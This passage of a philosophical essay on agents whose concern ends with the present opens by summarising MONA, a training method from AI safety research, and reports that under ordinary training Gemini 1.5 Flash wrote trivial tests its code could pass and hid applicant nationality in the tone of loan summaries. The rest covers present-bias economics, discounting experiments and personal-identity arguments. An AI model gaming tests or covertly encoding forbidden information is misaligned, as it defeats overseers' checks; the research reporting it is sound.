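Farquhar and colleagues treat the span as something for trainers to choose. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts each action in the light of all the rewards that follow it in the episode. Their method, MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), uses only the reward for the current step, plus an approval score from an overseer who judges how useful the step looks for the future. At each step the agent maximises

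*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happens later. They prove that an agent with this objective has an incentive to control the rewards for its current step but not those for later steps. The aim is to prevent schemes in which an early step prepares the way for a later, undeserved reward.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, it often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged passed them all. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

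In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Ordinary training produced a higher score, because the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. With MONA it scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

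These two experiments had only two steps each, so they compare a span of one step with a span of two. In Camera Dropbox, the spans ranged from one step to fifty. With accurate approval, the one-step agent put a single box in the hole, and agents with longer spans were more likely to block the camera. The span moves forward with each step, within an episode whose end is fixed. A longer span does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

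An agent with a one-step span can still learn, through the approval score, to take steps that pay off much later, provided the overseer can see why they are useful. In a variant of the loan experiment, the approval score came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The summaries again came to signal nationality, although the model was still trained over only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues add that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee anything about the model's motives. If developers have given a model a character, it may pursue long-term schemes that its training never rewarded.

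### Whose reason the boundary serves

Farquhar and colleagues say that most environments have a natural step, such as a turn of dialogue or a single request to a web server. They advise trainers to use the longest step that overseers can evaluate accurately, but to keep it safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. For a very capable agent, that may mean a very short step.

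This gives the overseers, not the agent, a reason to prefer one length to another. If better tools allowed them to check ten turns of dialogue as reliably as one, they could make the step ten times as long without changing anything about the agent. It would be odd to conclude that results nine turns away had begun to matter to the agent. Similarly, a bell that ends an exam at noon signals when candidates must stop writing, but it gives them no reason to care about the exam, or to stop caring about anything else at noon.

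An agent that cares only about the present could not adopt the overseers' reason for a short span as its own. The overseers want to prevent later harm, and the agent gives no weight to harm that falls after its present ends. If that harm gave the agent a reason to accept the boundary, its concern would already extend past the boundary.

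## The length of the present in models and measurements of choice

An agent cannot adopt its overseers' reasons for a boundary as its own, but its choices may show where its present ends. If it will wait five minutes for a larger reward but not ten, its present presumably lasts between five and ten minutes. Economists have a standard model of people who favour the present, and some have run experiments to find out when that present ends.

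### A present of one period

The model is called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and it divides time into periods. As Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, present it, an agent in period *t* maximises

*U*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *β*[*δu*(*t* + 1) + *δ*²*u*(*t* + 2) + *δ*³*u*(*t* + 3) + …],

where *u*(*t*) is the pleasure or pain of period *t*. The factor *δ*, usually close to 1, represents ordinary impatience and applies again for each further period of delay. The factor *β* applies only once, to everything after the present period. If *β* = 0.7 and *δ* = 1, a pleasure counts in full this period and at 70 per cent in any later one.

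Suppose exercise causes 6 units of discomfort on the day and brings 8 units of health later. With *β* = 0.7, the agent won't exercise today, because the health counts for only 5.6. But it would like to exercise tomorrow, because the discomfort and the health are then both in the future and the net gain is 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4. When tomorrow comes, the discomfort is immediate again, so the agent puts off exercise for another day.

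An agent who cares only about the present has *β* = 0. Ericson and Laibson restrict *β* to values above zero, so this case lies just outside the model as economists use it. An agent with a *β* as small as 0.001 still prefers to exercise tomorrow and might book a class, whereas an agent with *β* = 0 has no preference about tomorrow.

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's model of self-control comes closer to an agent who cares only about the present. It describes a person as a far-sighted "planner" in conflict with a series of "doers", each of which lasts one period and wants only that period's pleasure. A doer therefore has *β* = 0, although the whole person doesn't. In a later model by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, the far-sighted self must use self-control to make the current short-run self exercise today. Getting the short-run self to commit to exercise tomorrow is easy, because it doesn't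 care what happens then.

The formula does not fix the length of a period, so the modeller has to choose one. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, observe that researchers usually take it from their data, using monthly periods for monthly figures. If those figures really result from thirty daily decisions, each slightly biased towards the present, researchers using such a model will estimate a very large monthly impatience. The model will then poorly predict how the same people choose between a pleasure now and a pleasure in a month. Ericson and Laibson point out that models with annual periods treat consumption at any time this year as immediate.

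When *β* = 0, it can be impossible to tell from the data how long the present lasts. Suppose two agents each receive thirty units on 1 June. The one whose present lasts a day uses all thirty at once, and the one whose present lasts a month uses one a day. Both have a monthly total of thirty.

### A hundred units and a present of one hour

Hourly records would distinguish those two agents, but even a complete record of consumption can be misleading if the boundary moves. Suppose an agent has 100 units at noon and will never receive more. Its present lasts one hour, so *d* = 1. When it consumes at rate *c*, its pleasure per hour is ln *c*, the natural logarithm of *c*, so an extra unit adds less pleasure the faster it is already consuming.

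If the boundary is fixed at one o'clock, the agent wants the largest total of ln *c* between noon and one. Shifting a unit from a period of fast consumption to a slower one always raises the total, so the best plan is a steady 100 units an hour. At half past twelve, the agent has 50 units and half an hour left, so it continues at the same rate and runs out at one o'clock.

If the boundary moves, the agent makes the same plan at noon, to spread its stock *W* evenly over the next hour at a rate of *W*/*d*. A moment later, its present reaches slightly past one o'clock, so it spreads what is left over a full hour again. It is always starting on a new plan and never finishes one. Its stock therefore falls at the rate

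*W*′(*t*) = −*W*(*t*)/*d*, which gives *W*(*t*) = 100 exp(−*t*/*d*).

After one hour it has about 37 units, and after two hours about 14.

This agent plans as though it will stick to its plan, and it won't. Economists call such an agent naive, and they call an agent that correctly foresees its later choices sophisticated. With logarithmic utility, the two behave identically. Suppose that a sophisticated agent controls its consumption only for a short time *ε*, after which its successors will consume at some rate *kW*, in proportion to whatever stock they have. If it consumes at rate *c*, it leaves them *W* − *εc*. Their consumption at any later moment is this amount multiplied by something that does not depend on *c*. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the only part of the agent's total that depends on *c* is

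*ε* ln *c* + (*d* − *ε*) ln(*W* − *εc*).

At the maximum, *ε*/*c* = *ε*(*d* − *ε*)/(*W* − *εc*). Cancelling *ε* and rearranging gives *W* − *εc* = (*d* − *ε*)*c*, so *c* = *W*/*d*. This does not depend on the successors' rate *k*, because one per cent more stock gives them one per cent more consumption at every moment, and with logarithmic utility that increase is worth the same however fast they consume.

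O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that naive and sophisticated agents sometimes behave the same way, but here that result depends on pleasure being the logarithm of *c*. If pleasure were the square root of *c*, a naive agent would still have 37 units after an hour and a sophisticated one would have 25. Saving is worth less to the sophisticated agent because it knows that its successors will keep some of the stock beyond the end of its present.

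### Why the leftover units are not a provision for the future

The agent has 37 units left at one o'clock because, at every moment since noon, it has wanted to keep some for the hour then ahead of it. At each moment it gave no weight to anything after that hour. At noon, for example, it kept units back only to use them before one, so the 37 units don't show that it was providing for its afternoon. The table compares its stock with that of an agent that cares equally about the whole of a fixed ten-hour present.

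| Hours since noon | Fixed boundary at one o'clock | Moving boundary, always one hour ahead | Fixed boundary at ten o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 37 | 90 |
| 2 | 0 | 14 | 80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7 | 50 |

The middle pattern doesn't show that the agent's concern ever stops, because an agent that cares about its whole future can produce the same pattern. It does so if its weights shrink by a factor of e, to about 37 per cent, with each hour of delay. Over all future time, these weights add up to one hour, the same total as for the agent that gives full weight to the next hour and none to anything later. With logarithmic utility, only this total affects how fast an agent consumes now, so both agents have 37 units left after one hour and 14 after two.

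An offer with a fixed delivery time would distinguish the agent that cares about its whole future from the agent with the moving boundary. Suppose each can give up one unit at noon for ten that will arrive at three o'clock. The first agent accepts, but the second refuses because three o'clock is outside its present. To find *d* from choices, one therefore has to control when the rewards arrive.

### A present that ends at random

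In all these cases, the agent's present has a definite length. Harris and Laibson (2013), in *Instantaneous Gratification*, let it end at random. They treat a person as a series of selves. At every moment there is the same small chance that the current self's present will end and a new self will take control. If this chance is *λ* per hour, the present lasts 1/*λ* hours on average. An outcome at delay *t* has weight *δᵗ* if the present is still going on and *βδᵗ* if it has ended, so its expected weight is

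(1 − *β*) exp(−(*γ* + *λ*)*t*) + *β* exp(−*γt*),

where *γ* = −ln *δ*. Harris and Laibson assume that *β* is above zero, but one can see what happens to present-only concern by setting *β* = 0 and, to leave out ordinary impatience, *δ* = 1. The expected weight is then exp(−*λt*), which is simply the probability that the present will last until *t*.

With an average present of one hour, these are exactly the weights of the agent that cared about its whole future but counted each hour less than the one before. An agent that cares only about its present may therefore choose as an ordinary impatient agent does, if it cannot tell when its present will end. A large enough reward can make up for a delay. A present with this average length has about a 5 per cent chance of lasting three hours, so 10 units of pleasure due then are worth half a unit now, and 100 units are worth five. The weights are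 graded because the agent is uncertain where a sharp boundary lies, not because the boundary is vague. After forty minutes, the agent still expects its present to last another hour on average, so from its point of view the boundary keeps moving.

Harris and Laibson then let *λ* grow without limit, which shrinks the average length of the present to zero. Their model of saving still works in this limit because the future keeps a weight of *βδᵗ*. They find that the limiting case is a good approximation whenever the present lasts less than a month on average. Economists who study saving can therefore often ignore the difference between a present that lasts a second and one that lasts a week.

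This is no longer true when *β* = 0. The agent in the example consumes at rate *λW*, so it uses half its stock in 42 minutes if its present lasts an hour on average, and in 42 seconds if it lasts a minute. Harris and Laibson describe a related case, in which the desire to consume immediately outweighs the desire to spread consumption out. Each self then uses all its wealth during its instant of control. This burst adds nothing to its lifetime utility because pleasure rises less than in proportion to the rate of consumption, so even an infinite rate produces no pleasure in an instant.

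### When "now" ends in experiments

The shortest delays come from *Time discounting for primary rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007), a study that offered thirsty people in a brain scanner small amounts of juice or water, for example 2 millilitres immediately or 3 millilitres in five minutes. According to Ericson and Laibson, people strongly preferred to drink at once but were much more patient when the choice was between twenty minutes and twenty-five. Reward-related brain areas were also more active when one of the drinks was immediate. *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards* (McClure, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) had found the same for money with delays of weeks. When the researchers postponed every drink by ten minutes, the earliest one no longer produced this extra activity. So a drink due in ten minutes does not seem to count as immediate,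 and people's choices suggest that one due in five minutes doesn't either.

The present seems to last longer for money. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) studied 494 adults from two informal settlements in Nairobi. Each participant made 48 decisions about how to divide 400 or 600 Kenyan shillings between an earlier and a later date. Both amounts were several times what participants typically spent in a day. The earlier date was either the same day or some weeks away, and every shilling taken off the earlier payment added between 1.1 and 4 shillings to the later one. All payments went to people's phones, so money was equally easy to collect on every date, and 98 per cent of participants expected both payments to arrive on time.

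In some of Balakrishnan and colleagues' sessions, a same-day payment arrived within two hours of the start, usually while people were still filling in a final survey. In others it came by six in the evening, at least four hours after the session. When same-day payment was prompt, people put 47.7 per cent of the money on the earlier date if that date was today, and 44.9 per cent if it was weeks away. When it came by evening, the figures were 43.6 and 42.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers estimated *β* at 0.902 to 0.924 for prompt payments, while people treated end-of-day payments almost like payments weeks later. The study tested only these two timings, so "now" could have ended at any point between them.

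Money is awkward to use in testing the model, however, because the model applies to pleasures and pains, and people don't enjoy a payment until they spend it (unless receiving it is itself a pleasure). O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore favour experiments with unpleasant work, which people experience as they do it. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) found considerably more present bias for work than for money.

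In 2016, Ned Augenblick ran a study of people's preferences over short delays, registered as *Short-term discounting in real-effort task*. Ericson and Laibson report that, relative to a task now, people gave a weight of 0.94 to a task a few hours away, 0.91 to one a day away and 0.87 to one a week away. If "now" ended within the first few hours, the weight should have stayed close to 0.94 after that. Ordinary impatience cannot easily explain the further fall. If the weight kept falling at the rate seen between a few hours and a week, it would be about 2 per cent after a year, which is far steeper discounting than O'Donoghue and Rabin consider realistic. The weight seems to decline gradually rather than in a single drop. One caution Ericson and Laibson give about these figures is that people who agree to extra work next week may make up for it by doing less of something else.

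In *Temptation* (Reddinger, 2025), workers divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days in advance or just before the work began. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. An immediate consequence may therefore have less pull when it is only probable. *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026) used sooner payments that came after 0, 2 or 30 days, and classed only those with no delay as immediate. These gaps are too wide to distinguish people whose present lasts ten minutes from people whose present lasts a day.

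### One length or several

The results for drinks and money are hard to reconcile with a single length for the present. A drink delayed by five minutes counted as "later" for a thirsty person, but a payment counted as "now" even though people got it only after finishing their decisions and, usually, part of a survey. Those tasks must often have taken more than five minutes. If each kind of reward has its own present, a thirsty man waiting for a payment has two presents at once, like the man with a toothache who was listening to a story.

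But people may have no such boundary. Psychologists usually describe discounting with a hyperbola, in which an outcome at delay *t* has weight 1/(1 + *kt*). This curve falls smoothly, steeply at first and then more gradually. Someone whose *k* is larger for drinks than for money will seem to have a shorter "now" for drinks, although neither curve has a boundary. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a special weight on the present is closer to the truth, but they acknowledge that little evidence compares the two descriptions directly. In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward* (2024), 28 people discounted food more steeply than money, and exponential discounting, which also gives the present no special weight, described their choices about both.

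### Whether a measured length could justify a boundary

Even a sharp and stable drop at, say, two hours would not show that people's concern ends there. In Nairobi, people still gave money more than 90 per cent of its weight after "now" had ended, whereas an agent who cared only about the present would have given it none. The experiments measure how far people *favour* the present, and people can do that while still caring a great deal about next week.

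If an agent really did care only about the present, someone could directly measure the length of its present, *d*. The agent might accept 10 units later in exchange for 1 unit now whenever the delay was 59 minutes or less, and refuse whenever it was 61 minutes or more. Its present would then last about an hour. Suppose the agent now wonders whether to count a pain due in 70 minutes. Its past choices show only that it has ignored such pains before. If it decides to count this one, it will not have made a mistake, and the next measurement will give a longer *d*.

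If measurements set the boundary of the present, that boundary would also depend on things that seem irrelevant to whether an outcome matters. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that firms could change what people choose by slightly changing the timing in a contract. With the boundary set this way, a shop could make a charge matter less by moving it from checkout to six in the evening.

Economists disagree about how much people's choices should count in judging their welfare. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge how well off people are by setting *β* = 1, which removes the special weight on the present. Ericson and Laibson use the term "present-focused" preferences, because "bias" implies that favouring the present is a mistake. They also describe a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel for a standard of welfare that never overrules a choice and therefore sometimes cannot rank two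 options. It would often be unable to rank options for an agent with a moving boundary, since such an agent may refuse an exchange at noon and accept the same one an hour or so later.

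## Whether any boundary is non-arbitrary

We may be able to infer from an agent's choices that its present lasts an hour, but not why it should end there. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink argues that anyone who limits concern to part of a life has no good place to set the limit. His argument poses a dilemma for critics of prudence who say that a present self gets nothing back from a sacrifice for a later self.

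### Brink's dilemma

The critic judges sacrifices from the standpoint of a part of a person, and that part must have some length. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The part is either a momentary slice or a longer person segment.
2. Whatever leads the critic to divide the person seems an equally good reason to divide the parts, so the division continues down to the slice.
3. But a slice does not last long enough to act or to receive the benefits of earlier actions, so it makes no sense to ask whether anything compensates it.
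4. If the critic stops at a segment instead, nothing explains why the division should stop at that length.
5. Segments also overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them. To tell whether a sacrifice pays off for the one who makes it, we need a definite subject, and segments don't give us one.
6. So we should judge sacrifices from the standpoint of the whole person.

The claim that the division continues down to the slice is a challenge rather than a proof, and it has no force against a critic with a specific reason to stop at some length. For instance, someone who thinks sensations belong to one subject only if we feel them together has a reason, even if a weak one, to stop at the span of experience.

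The number of overlapping segments is very large even if we count only in whole days. In a life of *N* days, day *k* belongs to *k*(*N* − *k* + 1) segments, because a segment that includes it can start on any of *k* days and end on any of *N* − *k* + 1. For someone halfway through a life of eighty years, or 29,220 days, today is day 14,610 and belongs to about 213 million segments, of which only 14,610 end today.

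An agent that cares only about the present can ignore most of this variety, because its present starts at the moment of choice and only the end is in doubt. That still leaves 14,611 possible last days. Fixing the length of the present, *d*, would select one, but the agent would then have to explain why it chose that length. For this agent, lacking a definite subject is the same problem as not knowing where its present ends.

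### Differences that give no reason

So far the agent has only failed to answer a question, but on Meghan Sullivan's account of rationality that failure would be a fault. According to Campbell's (2019) review of her book *Time Biases*, Sullivan defends a Non-Arbitrariness Principle, that a prudentially rational agent's preferences "are insensitive to arbitrary differences". A difference is arbitrary if it gives the agent no prudential reason to prefer one thing to the other. Sullivan thinks the principle explains what is wrong with the endowment effect, in which people value a thing differently merely because they have owned it for a while.

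Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, describes how Sullivan uses the principle against near bias, the tendency to care less about events the further off they are. Sullivan argues that near-biased preferences are irrational because they are sensitive to distance from the present, which is an arbitrary difference. An agent who cares only about the present will reject the premise that this difference is arbitrary, since it thinks what matters is whether a pain is present.

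A narrower argument does not need that premise. Suppose the agent's present lasts one hour. To prevent a pain due in 59 minutes and 59 seconds, the agent will accept almost as much pain now, but it will accept none to prevent an equal pain due two seconds later. Even someone who thinks nearness matters can hardly think that two seconds matter this much. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, points out that Sullivan's principle covers such cases, because it rules out preferences that exaggerate a relevant difference as well as those that respond to an irrelevant one.

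The agent might reply that the two pains differ in kind, because one is "a pain in my present" and the other is not. Smartt discusses a similar move in an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome, yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home. He can make these preferences consistent by splitting "staying at home" into two outcomes, one of which is cowardly because he has turned down the mountains. Broome worries that anyone could escape any charge of inconsistency this way. He therefore adds a requirement of indifference: some differences between outcomes are too slight to make it rational to prefer one. A two-second delay looks like a good candidate. Maurice can at least appeal to cowardice, which people recognise as a reason, whereas an agent that appeals to "in my present" only restates where it has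 drawn its line.

Craig Callender has challenged the principle itself, arguing that it applies only to *pure* time preferences, which concern timing as such, and that we can't identify any in real people. Someone who wants a doughnut today instead of next week may dislike waiting or doubt that next week's doughnut will arrive. Smartt answers that we shouldn't give up a standard for preferences just because it is hard to find out what someone prefers. Callender's challenge is weaker still against an argument about present-only concern, which is a pure time preference by definition. The agent ignores a pain that is certain to come, and only because of its date.

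### A threshold of psychological connection

Perhaps the boundary should depend on psychology instead of elapsed time. Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, and these usually weaken over time. An agent might care about its future for as long as enough of these connections remain.

Hedden considers a threshold of this kind for belief. Under a standard rule, when you learn something new, your earlier self's opinions about what would follow from it should determine your new beliefs. The rule seems to depend on whether the earlier self was really you, which can be unclear. One could instead treat the earlier self's opinions as fully binding if the two of you are psychologically related to at least a certain degree, and as not binding at all otherwise. Hedden objects that any such threshold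 would be arbitrary, and that it would make it harder to answer the deeper question of why the relation should affect what you ought to believe.

The objection also applies to concern. Suppose an agent's connection to its future self falls by one percentage point a month, and the agent cares about that self as long as the connection is at least 90 per cent. Its present lasts ten months. With a threshold of 89 per cent, it would last eleven, and nothing special happens to the agent's mind in the eleventh month.

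The obvious way to avoid a threshold is to let concern weaken along with the connections. Parfit defends such a discount rate in a passage that Brink quotes, arguing that "it can be rational to care less, when one of the grounds for caring" holds to a lesser degree. Hedden doubts that anyone could turn the corresponding idea about belief into a precise formula. A formula for concern is easy, since the agent can multiply the value of each outcome by the strength of the connection. But then an outcome a month away has a weight of 0.99 and one four years away has a weight of 0.52, so the agent no longer cares only about the present.

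### Personites

Mark Johnston and Eric Olson have pointed out that, on some views, Brink's segments are much more than ways of dividing up a life. Perdurantists believe that people have parts in time as well as in space. Dietz (2018) explains in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?* that if I spend the morning in my flat and the afternoon in the library, a perdurantist thinks that one part of me is in the flat and another is in the library. Johnston calls such person-like parts "personites", and Olson calls them "subpeople".

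Dietz gives an argument for taking a person's temporal parts seriously as agents. If an exact copy of you came into existence, had the same thoughts and feelings as you for five years, and then ceased to exist, we would surely count it as an agent. The part of you that exists during those five years is just like the copy, so it is hard to see why that part should not be an agent too.

Johnston's main example, retold in Pautz's *Johnston's Puzzle about Personites* (2014), is his own decision to spend May learning Hungarian before a trip to Budapest. Pautz calls the personite that exists only during that agonising month "Shorty". Shorty has to take all the lessons and never gets to Budapest. Johnston argues that if Shorty's interests matter as a person's do, the decision to take lessons was morally wrong. Olson's *Ethics and the generous ontology* (2010) makes the same point about sacrifices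 for tomorrow, which cannot benefit a subperson that exists only today. The problem extends beyond perdurantism, because personites also exist on some views that deny that people have temporal parts, according to *Are personites a problem for endurantists?* (2020).

Johnston and Olson see these results as a problem for the metaphysics, but the results also strengthen Brink's dilemma. Each personite is a definite subject, but there are a great many of them, and their interests conflict. Shorty is worse off for the Hungarian lessons, while a personite that lasts until the end of the trip may benefit from them.

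The agent also cannot tell by introspection which of these personites it is. Register (2023), in *How to Explain the Importance of Persons*, points out that such overlapping beings share a brain and so seem to share every thought and feeling. Suppose an agent thinks at noon, "I care only about myself." A personite that will end at one o'clock and another that will end at two both have that thought, and both have the same evidence.

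Dietz suggests that the personites who share a body, taken together, have stronger reasons to care about the near future, because more of them will be there to enjoy it. To avoid choosing one personite, one could give a vote to each of the 213 million that include today. A benefit *n* days from now would then have a weight of 1 − *n*/14,611, so a benefit twenty years away would count half as much as one today. But the agent's concern would fade evenly until the end of its life, with no earlier boundary. Dietz adds that the counting may fail if time is infinitely divisible, because infinitely many personites would last long enough to enjoy the benefit and infinitely many would not.

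### Basic desires and rough lines

An agent could refuse to justify its boundary. Perhaps caring about the next hour is a basic preference that needs no reason, like preferring vanilla to chocolate. But vanilla and chocolate taste different, whereas a pain just inside the hour may feel exactly the same as one just outside it.

Parfit imagined a man whose desires seem irrational even though they are basic. As *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* (Latham, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes him, he is normal except that he doesn't care about pleasures or pains on future Tuesdays, and he knows that nothing about Tuesdays is special. He would presumably choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Anyone who says that basic desires are beyond criticism has to excuse him too, which some philosophers may be willing to do. Timmerman notes a similar problem for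 Sullivan. If she lets people's desires justify one odd preference for a lesser good, it is hard to see why they could not justify time bias. Even if this defense works, it works equally well for an agent who cares only about the current hour, only about the current six minutes, or about every day except Tuesday, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one boundary over another.

A more modest defence is that there may be a reason to draw a line somewhere, though not at any exact point. A country can have reasons to set its voting age near eighteen, and to pick a definite age so that everyone can follow the rule, but no reason to prefer eighteen to eighteen years and one week. Similarly, an agent might have good reason to care about roughly the next hour, and might settle on sixty minutes for convenience.

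But a voting age is a rough substitute for something else, such as mature judgement, and nobody believes that judgement arrives on a person's eighteenth birthday. The boundary of an agent's present isn't a substitute for anything, and the agent thinks a pain just outside it really does not count.

Choosing a boundary for the present out of convenience is harmless only if little depends on the choice. Suppose a severe pain is due in sixty and a half minutes and the agent could easily prevent it. If the agent decides that the present lasts sixty minutes, the pain doesn't matter to it, but if it decides on sixty-one, letting the pain happen is terrible. The agent can't say whether its choice was harmless until it has decided which length to judge by.

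An agent may have a good reason to set a minimum length for the present. The man at the stove does, because he needs time to feel some relief. No similar fact sets a maximum, so "roughly an hour" is as hard to justify as "exactly an hour".

### Successive selves

Perhaps the length of the present depends on the context or on the agent's own choice, much as Craig's present has no length until one says what it is the present of. Parfit's work on identity gives this idea some support. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, argued that a person's identity over time is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature, and he proposed a way of thinking that would recognise this. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, explains that we could talk this way by using "I" only for the part of our lives to which we now have the strongest psychological connections, and speaking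 of the rest as belonging to earlier and later selves.

In Parfit's best-known illustration, a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that her husband cannot release her from a promise she made to someone else.

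Parfit allows that we decide when to start talking about a new self, much as historians decide where Medieval England stops, but he does not think every choice is equally good. The wife can't choose what she believes about her husband, and it may be more accurate to describe his life as that of two selves than as that of one. If the husband's ideals collapsed in a single week, that week would be a much better boundary than the week before, but if they faded evenly over twenty years, no year would be a better boundary than any other. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit's view leaves it up to us how much connection a "past self" requires, and our criteria will be somewhat arbitrary.

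Parfit is untroubled by cases without a clear answer. He thinks that once we know how far the Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of the English people and their political system, there is nothing more to find out about whether a nation survived. A historian may need no further answer, but someone who cares only about their present self and is deciding whether to pay into a pension that starts in ten years needs to know whether the person who receives it will still be that self.

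The view also offers little support for a sudden end to concern. For Parfit, the connections between successive selves differ only in degree from the connections within one self. He assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can plausibly give it less importance, but no importance only in extreme cases. Losing one's lifelong ideals may be extreme enough, but people don't normally change that much in an hour. Selves divided only by such changes would usually last for years, so an agent who cared only about its present self would often behave much like a prudent person.

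### Several persons in one life

Some philosophers go further and hold that people's attitudes help determine how long a person lasts. According to *Prudence and Person-stages*, "person" may refer to whatever we organise our person-directed practices around, so a community with different practices could have different persons in it. Braddon-Mitchell and West, in *Temporal phase pluralism*, point out that such theories cause trouble when a choice will affect personal identity. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to become a nun. She now believes that she would not survive a complete change of convictions. If she enters the convent, she will believe that she is the same person who entered it. Whether the choice ends her life seems to depend on which of these attitudes counts, and the choice determines whether she ever has the later one.

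Braddon-Mitchell and West solve the problem by allowing a single sequence of stages to make up several persons. The woman's life might contain one person who ends when her convictions change and another who lives to old age, and nobody has to decide which of them is real. They accept that Brink's definite subject is missing and explain why we can often manage without one. But their solution does not help an agent who cares only about its present stage find its boundary, because each person has a different one.

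In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs defends a milder view, on which our thoughts help settle which of many overlapping things we refer to as "I" but do not affect how long anything lasts. *Self-Making and Subpeople* (2022) uses the idea that our beliefs about ourselves help fix our boundaries to answer the moral problems about subpeople. An agent that thought of itself as lasting one hour might therefore be right. But if it expects a pain in fifty minutes and starts to think of itself as lasting only forty, it has changed what "I" refers to, and something with the same nerves will still be in pain. An agent that may choose its length also needs a basis for choosing. It has one only if it already has a present whose contents matter to it, and in that case its length is already settled.

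### The shortest agent

The best case for a natural unit is that some parts of a person are too short to be agents. Dietz observes that reflection and deliberation take time, so a momentary slice may not qualify. He also suggests that, if people have temporal parts, the most basic actions belong to the shortest-lived parts able to perform them. For example, I raise my arm only because some brief part of me does. An agent might therefore identify with the shortest part of itself that can deliberate or act. It could reject any shorter part because that part would not be an agent.

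The question "why not longer?" is harder, since longer parts of a person also deliberate and act. A present that lasts only one deliberation has the drawback of ending with the choice, so none of the results count. A unit can be natural in one respect without being a natural limit to concern. A breath has a clear beginning and end, but nobody would say that a pain matters only until the end of a breath. Hedden's question about psychological relations applies to deliberations and breaths too. The agent must explain why its concern should stop where the unit does, as well as show that the unit is real.

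### Whether whole persons do better

Since persons are also segments, one could ask Brink why concern should stop at the end of a person. He answers that persons are the maximal segments and also seem to be the most salient. Many of the things we value are ways of living, and we can judge whether we have achieved them only by considering a whole life. The parts of a person also have to cooperate, if only because, as Korsgaard stresses, they share one body. Brink compares them to the overlapping strands of a rope, which we can pick out individually, though the rope itself stands out more.

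A person is maximal, so no part of that person has been left out, but it is less clear why this should matter. The philosopher Theodore Sider has argued that consciousness is a maximal property, meaning that a large part of a conscious being is not itself conscious, much as a large part of a house is not a second house. If so, Shorty is not conscious and has no interests to protect. Dietz replies that Shorty still has everything that consciousness involves apart from the condition of not being part of something larger. Sider accepts that this property exists and calls it consciousness*. We might then wonder why anyone should care about consciousness and not consciousness*, since a miserable month of Hungarian lessons does not seem to become less miserable because someone's life continues in June.

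A whole person is the largest unit only among the segments of one life. A family is larger, and so is the group of all people who will ever live. Sidgwick explained why concern should not spread to these groups by appealing to the distinction between one individual and another, which he said common sense regards as "real and fundamental" (quoted in Brink). This is a substantial claim about persons that would justify the boundary if it were true, but Parfit denies that the distinction is so deep.

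Salience varies from person to person. Dietz quotes Galen Strawson, who says that the remoter past and future do not seem to be *his*, although they belong to the human being GS. For Strawson, a short-lived self is more salient than the whole life. Salience can also change from hour to hour. During a severe toothache, most of us find the next hour far more salient than the next decade. If salience justified a boundary, it would sometimes justify a very short one.

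Brink also considers the worry that a whole person is never "all there" at the time of acting, since much of the person's life is past or still to come. He replies that every segment has the same problem, and that a nation can go to war although only a few of its citizens make the decision. The present self can act for the whole person as those citizens act for the nation. This explains how a whole person can act, but the first second of an hour could represent the hour in the same way.

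Register tries to explain why persons matter without appealing to the fact that they are maximal or salient. On his account, a being matters as persons do when it is the object of a pattern of self-concern, a set of attitudes through which someone singles out one thing and values it. When you stub your toe, for example, the pain makes the event bad, and you represent the toe as part of you. Personites may have the same thoughts as you, but those thoughts are about the person. This gives a reason to draw the boundary at whole persons that does not apply to every segment, at least for people who think of themselves as we usually do. But if an agent's attitudes were all directed at the next hour, the same account seems to single out that hour. The boundary would then depend on the agent's concern, although the agent was looking for a boundary to determine how far its concern should reach.

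The boundaries of a whole person are less arbitrary than those of an hour, because birth and death are enormous changes and the end of an hour usually brings little change. But this advantage depends on facts about persons that one has to defend separately. Philosophers who doubt those facts can ask about persons what Brink asks about segments.

### Two ways to avoid choosing

There are only two ways to get a scope for concern that could not just as well have been a little smaller or larger.

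| What counts | Could less count? | Could more count? |
|---|---|---|
| This instant | No | Yes |
| The next hour | Yes | Yes |
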